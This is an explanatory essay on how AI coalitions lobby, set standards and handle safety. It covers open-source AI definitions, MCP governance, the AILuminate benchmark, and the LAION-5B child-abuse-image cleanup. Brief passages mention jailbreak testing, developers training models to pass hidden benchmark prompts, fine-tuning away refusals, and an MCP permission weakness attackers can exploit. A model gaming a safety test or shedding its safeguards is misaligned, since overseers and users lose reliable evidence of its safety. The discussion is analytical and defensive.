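The AI Alliance's Association presents its campaign as a defence against opponents who are "well-organized and well-funded". On its membership page, it warns that regulation could block open models, but names neither the opponents nor a particular bill. The campaign's model is the 1997 Clinton framework, which said the private sector should lead the development of internet commerce.

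In September, the Open Source Initiative and the Open Forum for AI, whose policy work the Initiative leads, made a different request. *We Must Open the Frontier* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) calls for more investment and more collaboration among universities, industry and government to develop American open models. Neither the Initiative nor the AI Alliance appears among the July letter's signers, although IBM, Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI do.

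The Initiative's statement also distinguishes open-source AI from open weights. The July letter begins with the achievements of open-source software and then argues for models that anyone can download, which is a lower standard. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the training data information the Initiative's definition requires. A law protecting open weights could therefore help companies that publish very little about how they made their models.

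Congress was considering both support and restrictions. By mid-September its members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). A Senate draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

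In December, the Business Software Alliance, a conventional trade group, also urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Two days later, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious proposals for regulating advanced models. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release. None of the three had become law by early December. A power to act before release matters most for open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

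### Whom a coalition represents

Critics of coalition lobbying make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Large sponsors pay for the policy work.
2. The sponsors' interests differ from those of ordinary developers and the public.
3. The coalition rarely polls its members before it takes a position.
4. It therefore misstates its support when it claims to speak for the open-source community.

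The first premise clearly fits the Association, which pays for its policy work with members' dues. It fits the Open Forum for AI less well, because a university leads it. The European paper falls between the two. Four of its six signers were nonprofits, but GitHub belongs to Microsoft, and EleutherAI has received money from Hugging Face.

Whether large and small companies have different interests depends on the rule. Meta and a small startup could both oppose the first version of SB 1047, Meta because it might have to comply and the startup because it wanted to use Meta's next model. They might disagree about a law that required large developers to publish details of their training data. The public's interests are broader than either company's, because a company that saves money with an open model does not suffer all the harm if somebody else uses that model in an attack.

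There is less evidence for the third premise. The Alliance's statement against SB 1047 describes work by IBM, Meta, Databricks and other members but does not mention a vote. In its letter on the New York bill, AI Alliance Association (2025) wrote as "representatives of the open source AI community", in which it included developers, academic experts and nonprofits. The Alliance announced the Association's incorporation that same month, so the new body had little time to consult anyone.

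The community was also divided. Berkeley's computing college was a founding member of the Alliance, yet Russell, who teaches at Berkeley, supported SB 1047. He doesn't speak for the university, nor does its membership commit its researchers to the Alliance's position. Similarly, the Linux Foundation signed the July letter, but Anthropic, which belongs to it as a sponsor of the Agentic AI Foundation, publicly disputed parts of the letter.

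Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. A coalition that has not polled its members doesn't know how many agree, but most of them may. The problem is clearer when a text uses support for one idea as evidence of support for another. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, which opposed the bill, cited a "vast majority of stakeholders" who favoured open-source AI, but somebody could favour open-source AI and still support the bill.

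One defence of coalitions is that unhappy members can leave. Leaving is easy in the Alliance's charity, where membership is free, but a small member that leaves quietly has little effect on the next letter. A company paying $75,000 a year can threaten to leave more effectively. Members may also stay for the technical work and ignore the lobbying, so a low rate of departures is weak evidence that they agree with it.

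A better defence is that small developers have few other ways to be heard. Lambert and Xu offered their article to many media outlets, and all turned it down. A volunteer group is even less likely to have someone who can follow a bill for months. The European paper gave legislators information about unpaid, informal projects that a large company might not have thought to mention. This justifies coalitions speaking for small developers, but also makes it more important that they ask those developers what they want.

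Interests can also coincide. Foundation Capital says that everyone in the fight is self-interested and that the question is whose interests align with yours. Nvidia may want cheap open models because they increase demand for its chips, and a hospital may want the same models to keep patient data on its own computers. The hospital benefits regardless of Nvidia's motive. But the two might disagree about a safety test that delayed releases, so their agreement on one rule is weak evidence that they will agree on another.

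### What research on capture adds

A stronger charge is regulatory capture, which means that an industry has turned regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. Wei, Ezell and colleagues reviewed theories of capture and interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. They accept that industry participation is an important part of making policy. Capture requires a policy that puts private interests above the public's, so a company's presence in a coalition is not enough to prove it.

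The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or shaping what policymakers discuss, as a channel of influence. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine the control of information.

A coalition can use all four channels by getting lawmakers to think first about China or competition, lobbying on a bill, funding university projects and supplying the technical facts. These activities can also correct a legislator's mistake, as when the Alliance pointed out that nobody can switch off a downloaded model. The interviews show where experts suspect influence, but they don't measure how often it changes a law or whether open-source coalitions have more of it than makers of closed models.

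The three episodes don't settle the matter. California removed a shutdown duty that open developers could not have met, which probably improved the bill for everyone. The veto is harder to judge, because people still disagree about whether SB 1047 would have served the public. Closed-model companies could also capture regulation, for example by supporting tests that only they could afford.

### Ways to make claims of support checkable

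Coalitions can use several safeguards, which reveal different things:

| Safeguard | What outsiders learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded vote | How many members agreed, and which ones | Small members may lack time to vote |
| Published dissent | What members objected to | Members who need a sponsor's money may keep quiet |
| Disclosed funding | Who paid for the policy work | Does not show who chose the position |
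| Separate policy committee | Which people approved the text | Large sponsors may dominate the committee |
| Signature by each supporter | Who accepted this exact text | Does not show how many refused |

Suppose a coalition of 200 members votes on a letter, with 60 in favour, 30 against and the other 110 not replying. The coalition could honestly write that 60 members support the letter and 30 oppose it. If it wrote only that it had 200 members, a legislator would probably assume that all 200 supported the letter, when only 60 had voted for it.

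A legislature may give a coalition only a few days to comment on an amendment, which can be too short to hold a vote. Collecting signatures is more practical then, because the coalition can send the letter with whatever names it has. The European paper and the July letter both worked this way. Outsiders can later examine an Open Source Initiative position through its board minutes, but these don't show what the wider community thinks.

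A separate policy committee spares researchers from having to approve lobbying, but its value depends on who sits on it. Seats and votes on the Association's committee depend on how much each member pays, so the committee will mostly reflect the views of the companies that pay the most. The Association could reserve some seats for startups, volunteer developers and universities, and publish their objections. Otherwise, it would be more accurate for the Association to sign its letters on behalf of its paying members than the open-source community.

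## How coalitions set standards

Coalitions also write their own rules, which companies may follow even when no law requires them to. These include definitions of terms, protocols for exchanging messages between programs, and benchmarks for comparing models.

| | Open Source AI Definition | Model Context Protocol | AILuminate benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Volunteers and staff of the Open Source Initiative | Developers in working groups | A working group at MLCommons |
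| Who decides | The Initiative's board | Eight maintainers, two of whom hold a veto | MLCommons |
| Why others comply | Reputation, or a funder or law that adopts the definition | Products that ignore it may be unable to connect | Customers can compare grades |

### Voting on a definition

The Open Source Initiative began coordinating work on a definition of open-source AI in 2022, and its board wanted a finished text by October 2024. Participants included people from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, EleutherAI and the Wikimedia Foundation. They took part as individuals, although the Open Source Initiative acknowledges that their employers were involved to varying degrees.

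Four working groups each examined an AI system and voted on which components people would need in order to use, study, change and share it. The organisers added up the votes and compared each component's total with the average. If the average was ten votes, a component with more than 20 counted as required, one with 15 to 20 as likely required, and one with fewer than five as not required.

This method measured the components' relative popularity. Fewer than half of them could get more than twice the average, even if every voter thought they were all essential. The vote was therefore a reasonable way to set priorities but a poor way to find out whether a majority wanted a particular component.

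The Initiative then revised the text through several drafts and held 21 online town halls. Before release, it wanted endorsements from at least five representatives of each of six groups: people who build AI systems, write licences, regulate, adapt systems, use them, or are affected by their decisions. Thirty supporters could meet that target regardless of how many people objected. The board made the final decision.

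### The compromise on training data

The definition lets developers withhold training data that they cannot legally share, if they describe it well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Open Source Initiative argues that data that is lawful to use in one country may not be legally safe to use in another, because countries differ on, for example, what is in the public domain. Its volunteers also considered the code for training and data processing more important than the data itself for changing a system.

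Luca Antiga, chief technology officer of the software company Lightning AI, wanted the definition to require the data, BigDATAwire (2024) reported. On this argument, source code is whatever determines how a program behaves. Much of a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so the data is at least part of its source. Someone who has only a description of the data can't check every example behind a biased answer.

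Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, defended the compromise by warning that an "ideologically pristine" standard that no model builder would meet could backfire. But none of the releases in Mozilla's 2026 review met even this softer requirement, so the compromise has so far done little to change how the largest developers behave. It may still matter to a research group that trains a model on medical records and can describe the records but not publish them.

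Critics also questioned the Initiative's independence, because its sponsors have included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Support from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation made the work on the definition less reliant on companies. The outcome doesn't suggest that Meta got the definition it wanted. The company publicly disagreed with the final text, and it did not disclose how it chose Llama's training data, which Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* described as conflicting with the definition. Sponsors could still have shared an interest in avoiding a requirement to publish everything.

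The dispute carried over into the Initiative's board election in March 2025. Richard Fontana and Bradley Kuhn, two longstanding figures in free-software law and policy, ran on a reform platform that included reopening the definition. After voting closed, the Initiative asked candidates to sign a board agreement that committed directors to support the board's decisions in public. Fontana and Kuhn altered the agreement before signing it, and the Initiative excluded them from the results.

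Nonprofit boards often expect directors to stand behind collective decisions, so the clause was not unusual. But enforcing it between the vote and the announcement meant members never learned how much support the critics had. The members' vote also formally only advises the board, which appoints the directors, so people who disliked the definition had no sure way to change it by voting.

The Open Source Initiative has since reopened discussion of its definition. In September 2026 it announced the *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a series of meetings that people can attend or offer to co-host. By 10 November it had held the first, on the future of the definition. Participants can raise objections, but the Initiative still decides whether to change the text.

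The Initiative cannot force anyone to follow its definition. It has no trademark on the phrase "open source", so it cannot sue a company for calling a restricted model open. It can say publicly that the company is wrong, and a government or foundation can make the definition a condition of funding.

### Grades instead of a single test

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, published in 2024, gives partial credit. The Initiative's volunteers took their list of components from it, but the framework sorts models into three classes:

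| Class | What the developer releases |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | The model's design and weights, with basic documentation and test results |
| II, Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus the code for training, testing and running the model |
| I, Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus the training data and a full research account |

A company that publishes well-documented weights under an open licence but no training code fails the Initiative's test, yet can reach Class III, "Open Model". If it later releases the code, it can move up a class, so it has a reason to release more even if it will never publish its data. But a customer who doesn't know there are two higher classes could mistake "Open Model" for full approval. Developers also report their own releases, so someone else has to check that the files are there.

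### How a protocol changes

Until July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) required an AI application and a tool's server to begin with a handshake, an exchange of messages that set up a session. The server then had to store information about that session. A company that ran ten copies of its server couldn't simply send each request to whichever copy was free, because only one copy had that information.

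In June 2025, *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) proposed removing the handshake. Each request would carry all the information a server needs, so any copy of the server could answer it. Kurtis Van Gent of Google sponsored the proposal. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the maintainers had approved the text and completed the work on it by May 2026, when they froze a trial version of the new specification. They published the final version on 28 July, about 13 months after the proposal.

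The project has tightened its procedure since then. Under the Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, as they stood in late November 2026, a similar proposal would go through these steps:

1. The authors take their idea to the working group for that subject, which must agree to sponsor it. If nobody sponsors a proposal within 180 days, the maintainers close it, but the authors can revive it later.
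2. The authors build a working prototype. A design on paper is not enough.
3. The senior developers, called Core Maintainers, review the proposal. They consider the prototype, the benefit to users of the protocol, the level of support and the fit with their roadmap.
4. They hold a recorded vote that stays open for seven days. More than half of all Core Maintainers must vote in favour, so an absence has the same effect on acceptance as a vote against.
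5. The authors write the final text. If the change affects how programs behave, someone must also supply tests covering the proposal's requirements.
6. The maintainers stop accepting new features two and a half months before a release. Developers of the main software kits then build and test the new version.

The next release is due on 30 March 2027, so a proposal has to be complete by mid-January. A late proposal has to wait for the following release, in September.

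The fixed vote improves on guidelines from a day earlier, which said that Core Maintainers decided at their fortnightly meetings but gave no threshold. The newer sponsorship rule also addresses a weakness. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), a companion to the handshake proposal, lists Alexander as both author and sponsor, even though a sponsor's job includes reviewing the proposal and checking the finished work. Under the newer rule, a sponsor acts for a working group or for the Core Maintainers, so other people must at least agree to back the idea.

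Outsiders can propose changes, but the maintainers largely set the agenda. They write the roadmap, and proposals outside its priorities face "a longer queue and a higher bar", in the words of the Model Context Protocol's roadmap (2026).

### Who the maintainers work for

No company has a reserved place among the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol. The project's original governance proposal tied membership to individuals to prevent any organisation from taking control of it and to keep experienced people when they changed jobs. Eight people can currently vote. Based on the employers named in early 2026 announcements, four work for Anthropic (David Soria Parra, Den Delimarsky, Peter Alexander and Paul Carleton). Van Gent works for Google, Nick Cooper for OpenAI and Clare Liguori for Amazon Web Services. The eighth, Caitie McCaffrey, appears to work for Microsoft.

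Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, a proposal needs five of eight votes. The four voters who work for Anthropic can't pass a proposal without a vote from another company, but they can block one by voting against it or not voting. Soria Parra and Delimarsky are also Lead Maintainers, who can veto any technical decision and appoint or remove the other Core Maintainers. Only Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, and six of the eight voters must then agree.

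These employees don't necessarily vote together or follow instructions from Anthropic. They must record decisions and the discussions behind them, and the Lead Maintainers are expected to explain their reasoning publicly. But Anthropic has influence over enough people to block a change it strongly opposed, and no rival does.

The maintainers kept full control of the protocol's technical direction after it was donated to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) project told its users that "little changes". However, the protocol became part of LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that also holds PyTorch, and LF Projects must now approve changes to the governance rules.

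Anthropic therefore can't take the protocol back or rewrite its governance alone. But it kept its strong position among the people who decide what goes into the specification. That position may weaken if the Lead Maintainers appoint more people from elsewhere, or strengthen if a maintainer moves to Anthropic from a competitor, because maintainers keep their role when they change employers.

OpenAI and Anthropic were evidently able to work together on MCP Apps, a shared way for tools to show charts and forms inside a conversation, while Anthropic still owned the protocol. The formal proposal for MCP Apps dates from 21 November 2025, more than two weeks before the companies announced the protocol's transfer. Nalley's claim that the transfer made this work possible is therefore doubtful, though the companies may already have been planning the transfer by then.

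### Why developers follow the protocol

Nobody has to use MCP, and its licence lets anyone copy and alter the specification. Companies adopt it because a tool that follows it can work with many AI applications. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported that its main software kits had reached almost half a billion downloads a month by July 2026. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the figure doesn't measure the number of users, but it suggests very wide use.

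The same popularity makes changes hard to refuse. A small company that built its product around sessions had to rewrite part of it after July or risk losing compatibility with newer applications. A copy of the old protocol would be of little use if popular applications stopped supporting it. The maintainers now promise at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. This gives small developers time to adapt but no say in the decision.

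### MLCommons and the AILuminate benchmark

MLCommons is a nonprofit engineering consortium whose members include chip makers, AI companies and universities. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of tests that companies use to compare how fast their hardware trains and runs models. Chip makers accepted common tests partly because customers had little reason to trust tests each company designed for itself.

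The AILuminate benchmark applies this approach to safety. An MLCommons working group with members from companies, universities and civil society developed the benchmark, and MLCommons released version 1.0 in December 2024. Testers send a chatbot thousands of prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and privacy. They then use other AI models, hidden from the chatbot's developers, to judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules.

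The MLCommons benchmark has about 12,000 practice prompts and a similar number of hidden prompts for official tests. If developers knew the hidden prompts, they could train a model to refuse those exact requests without making it safer in general. Keeping the prompts secret prevents this, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether they are fair or out of date. Outsiders can examine the practice prompts and the published method, but they must take MLCommons's word that the hidden prompts are similar.

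MLCommons grades most results against a reference based on smaller models that anyone can download. Suppose the reference gives unacceptable answers to 2% of the prompts. The grades would then be:

| Grade | Rule | Unacceptable answers in this example |
|---|---|---:|
| Excellent | Below 0.1%, whatever the reference | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | Roughly the same as the reference | 1% to 3% |
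| Fair | More than one and a half times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate | Above 6% |

"Good" thus means about as safe as some existing models, and a school or hospital may still be right to consider the remaining failures unacceptable. Companies can agree on a relative scale without first agreeing how much harm is tolerable, which is probably one reason they accepted it.

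No chatbot in the first official results was graded excellent. Ai2's OLMo, which meets the Open Source AI Definition, was graded poor, though Ai2 built it for research, not as a safe consumer product. Buyers therefore could not rely on the "open source" label as a sign of general quality.

Some of the companies that help pay for MLCommons, such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, also make models that it grades. They benefit from a benchmark that customers trust, but also from one that doesn't make their products look dangerous. Hidden prompts protect against cheating by one company, but they don't help if all the members prefer to leave out a hazard that they handle badly. Independent funding would help, as would publishing the working group's reasons for excluding a hazard.

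MLCommons later added French to AILuminate and, in October 2025, a trial test of how well models resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards. A grade is meaningful only with its version, language and date, because developers change their models far more often than a consortium revises its tests. Companies can decline to advertise a bad result, so they face the most pressure from AILuminate when customers ask for a grade before buying.

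### Why competitors may work together

Competitors take a legal risk whenever they agree on something. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal in itself, but they usually judge a technical standard by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. A shared protocol can easily pass this test because it lets a startup connect its tool to every large company's assistant. The engineers who design the protocol would be in serious legal trouble if they used their meetings to agree on what to charge for the connection.

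Companies can also use standards to exclude rivals. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipes. They followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court held in 1988 that this did not make them immune from antitrust law. A coalition can therefore face antitrust claims over a standard even if the vote followed its rules.

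The AI Alliance asks its project leaders to read out or display a warning at formal meetings. The warning tells participants not to exchange confidential information that could help competitors act together illegally, and that taking part "does not commit any participant to use any specific technology". It can't stop executives from talking privately, but it gives a junior engineer a reason to object when a discussion about file formats turns to next year's prices.

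The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives further protection to joint ventures that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of their founding agreement. Courts must then weigh the benefits and harms of the work a venture has disclosed, and a successful plaintiff can normally recover only its actual losses instead of three times as much. MLCommons has filed notices under this law.

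Registering a venture does not mean the government has approved it, and the law protects only conduct covered by the venture's notice. Congress extended the law to standards organisations in 2004, but only to those with open and balanced procedures that include a right of appeal. The extension does not cover the companies that take part in these organisations. The government publishes the notices, so outsiders can see who a venture's members are.

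The European Union has a similar ban on agreements that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standards agreement is normally lawful if anyone in the affected market can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt the standard, and everyone can get access to it on fair terms. MCP does well on most of these points. It is less clear whether participation is open enough, because anyone may write a proposal but only people the Lead Maintainers accept may vote. Falling outside the guidelines would not make the arrangement illegal, but the companies would have to justify it on its own merits.

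### People who were not in the room

One defence of these coalitions is that companies can hold them accountable by choosing whether to adopt their standards. If the MCP maintainers made bad decisions, companies could stop using the protocol. Another is that the people who have to build the products know what will work, which matters because a standard is only useful if it is implemented.

This defence works best for large adopters. Google or Microsoft could support a competing protocol and bring many users to it, but a small developer has to use the protocol that applications already support. A hospital patient may have even less choice. If the hospital's AI agent uses MCP to read medical records, the patient can't select the protocol and may never have heard of it.

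The Open Source Initiative made the most deliberate effort to include people affected by AI systems, by seeking their endorsements. Five representatives can't speak for everyone whose loan application was rejected by a computer, but MCP's voting rules and review criteria give affected people no formal role at all. Large companies have nonetheless adopted MCP far more readily than the definition. Adopting MCP makes a company's product more useful, whereas meeting the definition requires it to disclose things it would prefer to keep private, so the difference in adoption doesn't show that consultation makes a standard fail.

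Wide adoption is therefore good evidence that a standard suits the companies implementing it, but much weaker evidence that it suits everyone else. For example, MCP's maintainers plan to let servers notify AI applications of events without waiting for a request. Companies that run servers can explain in a working group why this would save them money, but nobody has the job of asking whether users would understand what their agents were receiving, or how they could turn it off. Every proposal must already include a section on security. The maintainers could also require one on the effects on users, and give consumer and patient groups time to comment before the vote.

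## Safety decisions and legal responsibility

MCP's maintainers can correct a mistake in the next version of the protocol, and most companies will adopt it. A coalition that publishes a model or a dataset cannot rely on people who already have a copy to replace it with a corrected version. The coalition's structure affects safety through how it chooses data, approves a release, sets terms of use and responds to problems after release.

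### Why the release decision is central

If users find a way to get an online model to help with a cyberattack, the company that runs it can add a filter, block accounts or switch the model off. A developer can't do this with downloaded weights, because people can run the model offline and the developer usually can't tell that a copy exists.

Publishing a safer version of a model doesn't stop people from using the old one. People usually install security updates for ordinary software because the flaw puts them at risk. A dangerous ability in a model may put other people at risk, so anyone who wants to use that ability will keep the old version. Users can also fine-tune a model to remove its trained refusals.

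The law cannot fully reverse the release of open weights. The European Commission (2025) lists recalling a model from the market among the measures it can request. A developer could take down its own page and ask other websites to remove their copies, but it couldn't delete copies on private disks. Whoever can refuse a release can therefore prevent the spread of copies that nobody could fully remove later.

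| Decision | BigScience's BLOOM | AI Alliance Managed Project | LAION's dataset LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Working groups | Project leaders, who must disclose its origin | LAION's volunteers |
| Release | Consensus, with the final say at Hugging Face | Project leaders, under a board's oversight | LAION |
| Terms of use | A licence that forbids listed uses | Apache 2.0, unless a board or its delegate approves an exception | An open licence, with advice against use in products |
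| Later problems | No permanent body of its own | Project leaders, under a board's oversight | LAION and everyone who holds a copy |

The AI Alliance's published rules for Managed Projects contain no separate step for approving a model's release, and they encourage contributors to "release early and often". This is good advice for code, because outsiders find mistakes that the developers can then fix, but it is riskier for weights. The release tests planned for Project Tapestry would add a check if the testers can stop a release.

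Temporary projects have particular difficulty handling problems that arise after a release. BigScience's volunteers had no duty to stay after publishing BLOOM. A nonprofit with employees can at least assign someone to answer reports of them, if it has the money to keep that person.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

BigScience released BLOOM under a Responsible AI License (RAIL). Anyone may use, change and share the model, even commercially, but the licence forbids thirteen kinds of use. Some of these, such as exploiting children, are already illegal, but the licence also forbids uses that most laws allow, such as giving medical advice with the model. Anyone who passes on BLOOM, or a model made from it, must impose the same limits on the next user.

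BigCode chose a similar licence for StarCoder, its code-writing model. The list of prohibited uses includes generating malware. Neither licence meets the Open Source Definition, which does not allow restrictions on fields of work.

Apache 2.0 is the default licence for models that the AI Alliance manages. It has no list of forbidden uses, and any exception to this default needs approval from a board or its delegate. A project leader who wanted to restrict a biology model would therefore have to persuade the board or its delegate, while a leader who saw no danger in the model could use the default licence.

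The Alliance accepts a wider range of licences for foundation models in Supported Projects, which members control, than for its own, because model licences are still developing and responsible-use terms are popular. When a project joins, the Alliance's operations committee and the leaders of the relevant working group decide which terms to accept. They can therefore routinely approve a restriction for a member's model that would need an exception for the Alliance's own model.

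### Whether anyone can enforce the limits

Supporters of these licences can argue that they influence users who have something to lose. A company's lawyers will read the terms before it builds a product, and the company may drop the project if the licence forbids the intended use. A website that hosts models can remove a model over a breach of its licence. The licensor can also sue the violator and end their right to use the model.

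Opponents reply that criminals will ignore the terms, and that a developer can't see what people do on their own computers. Somebody also has to bring the case, and since BigScience had no legal entity, that would presumably have to be a person or organisation with rights in the weights. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, so the licensor might have to rely on contract law, which is of little use against someone who got a copy elsewhere and never accepted the terms.

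BLOOM's licence could stop a helpful use of the model without preventing fraud. Suppose a hospital wants to use BLOOM to draft health advice for patients, which might help if a doctor checked it, but gives up the idea after reading the licence. A fraudster who wants to send fake medical bills could still download the model and never read the licence.

Licence restrictions still have some use, because respectable organisations can also do harm and are the most likely to obey them. But a coalition should not treat a licence as a substitute for testing a model before release.

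### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-documented safety failure in an open AI coalition began with LAION-5B, a dataset of image links and captions. LAION, the German association in the copyright case over a photographer's picture, took them from web pages archived by Common Crawl. People who want to train a model on the dataset download the images themselves.

LAION's engineers tried to remove illegal material with keywords and an AI model that analysed the pictures, but they knew some might remain. In 2021 the lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in LAION's public chat that there was "no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). In August 2022 somebody reported a suspicious entry on Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. One of LAION-5B's engineers replied seven months later that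 the link was dead and they had removed it anyway.

A tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard led David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, to investigate the dataset further in September 2023. US law prevents most researchers from viewing child abuse images, even to confirm what they are. Thiel therefore used hashes, which are digital fingerprints calculated from images. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service compared the hashes of images in the dataset with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can legally view such material, checked the matches.

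*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), published on 20 December 2023, reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. The day before, LAION (2023) had announced that it was temporarily withdrawing its datasets.

LAION later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the people responsible for a problem first, so they can fix it before it becomes widely known. The complaint is reasonable, but LAION had a poor record of responding to reports. Stanford had sent the links to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada, which could get the images taken down.

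### The cleaned version

LAION could delete its own copies of the dataset but could only urge everyone else to do the same. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that cleaning an open dataset or stopping its distribution is hard when no central authority hosts the data.

Publishing a corrected version was also dangerous, because anyone with the old dataset could compare the two and get a list of the links that LAION had removed. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that this had made the work much more complicated than finding the links and deleting them.

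LAION (2024) solved the problem by removing the links along with tens of millions of others, so that comparing the old and new versions of the dataset would not single them out. The Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplied about 16 million fingerprints of known abuse images. LAION could search for matches without opening any links because it had already calculated fingerprints of the images in its dataset in early 2023 to detect tampering.

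The search found 2,236 matching links, about one in every 2.6 million, including Stanford's 1,008. Human Rights Watch had also reported links to images that might reveal private information about children, and LAION removed those too.

LAION and Thiel disagree about how large the problem is. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead, and says this refutes claims of many thousands. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what Stanford had found. About 30% of the links Stanford checked were already dead, so some images may have been available to people who trained models earlier.

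LAION's figure is an upper bound only for images its partners already knew about. Its matching also relied on exact fingerprints, which change if somebody alters an image even slightly. The real total could therefore be higher, though nobody has shown that it is.

LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after withdrawing the original. One version leaves out about 65 million entries and a stricter one about 176 million. People who want access must state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research. LAION strongly advises against using the dataset in industry, but licensed it under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use.

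Models trained on the old dataset were harder to deal with. Stanford recommended that developers stop distributing them where feasible, particularly the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway, which had released that model, removed it from Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). By the end of 2023, Thiel already thought there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

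### What more staff or money would have changed

LAION described itself as a nonprofit with limited resources. More money alone would probably not have prevented the failure, because the most useful step was asking for help. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out all known abuse images while building the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. When it worked with such organisations in 2024, it received its first large list of fingerprints about two months after the withdrawal.

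A small group would still have needed special access. PhotoDNA's standard service allowed Stanford about five queries a second. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion images would take 37 years. LAION needed a list it could check the images against on its own computers, and a child-safety organisation had to trust LAION enough to supply one.

Amazon's experience gives an idea of what a richer organisation can do. Amazon (2026) told US senator Charles Grassley in a letter that it scans public web data before training its models. In 2025 its system flagged 1,098,047 items as possible child abuse material, and Amazon reported them all to the US clearing house for such reports. Its staff later confirmed only 4,376 of them, and Amazon withdrew the other 99.6%.

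Amazon needed human reviewers to correct those reports, and few volunteer groups could afford or legally do such work. But a group that only wants to clean a dataset can delete everything its system flags. Deleting a million harmless images would have shrunk LAION-5B by about 0.02%. LAION later gave up far more of the dataset than that to hide the links it had removed.

Paid staff would have helped most with reports from outsiders. An employee whose job was to read them could have answered in days instead of seven months, and might have treated one suspicious entry as a reason to check the rest. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, paid for the development of LAION's dataset. It could have required a check by child-safety experts before it paid for a release.

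### How ROOST pools safety tools

Robust Open Online Safety Tools, or ROOST, tries to spare small organisations from building their own safety systems. The US nonprofit launched in February 2025 with more than $27 million from companies and foundations. Its backers include OpenAI, Google, Discord and the games company Roblox.

ROOST develops and maintains open-source software for finding, reviewing and reporting harmful material. Discord contributed Osprey, which lets a safety team write rules for spotting abuse and investigate the activity those rules flag. Human reviewers can use another tool, Coop, to examine reports and decide what to do. The operator of a small website can adapt these programs instead of paying engineers to write new ones.

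Sharing code suits safety work because companies seldom compete over who is best at removing child abuse material, and an improvement by one can protect users of the others. But a volunteer group that installs a shared review tool still needs reviewers and permission to use the fingerprint lists, which child-safety organisations can't simply publish. If many websites rely on the same tool, they may also miss the same harmful material.

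### How maintainers fix security flaws in MCP

Someone who finds a security flaw in MCP's official software is supposed to tell the maintainers privately, through a reporting channel on GitHub. A public report would show attackers how to use the flaw before anyone could fix it. The maintainers check the report, prepare a fix, and then publish a new version with a notice of who needs to update.

If a mistake is in one company's server, only that company can correct it. The maintainers can warn users, but they don't control the thousands of independent tools that use the protocol. A flaw in the protocol itself takes longer to fix, because the maintainers have to change the specification and every company that follows it may then have to change its products.

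Nalley describes a weakness in how MCP applications get permission to use people's accounts. With older services, a developer usually registers an application in advance, so the service knows something about it. MCP lets applications and servers connect without prior contact, which attackers can exploit to trick a user into granting access.

One remedy is for an application to identify itself with a web address where the server can read its details. This makes it harder to impersonate a well-known company, although a dishonest developer can still register an address. The maintainers have also proposed registries of trusted software and tests of whether products follow the specification.

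AAIF has a working group on security and privacy, but the maintainers still decide what goes into the protocol. This makes them clearly responsible for the specification, but each company is responsible for installing any fixes.

### Who answers under the EU AI Act

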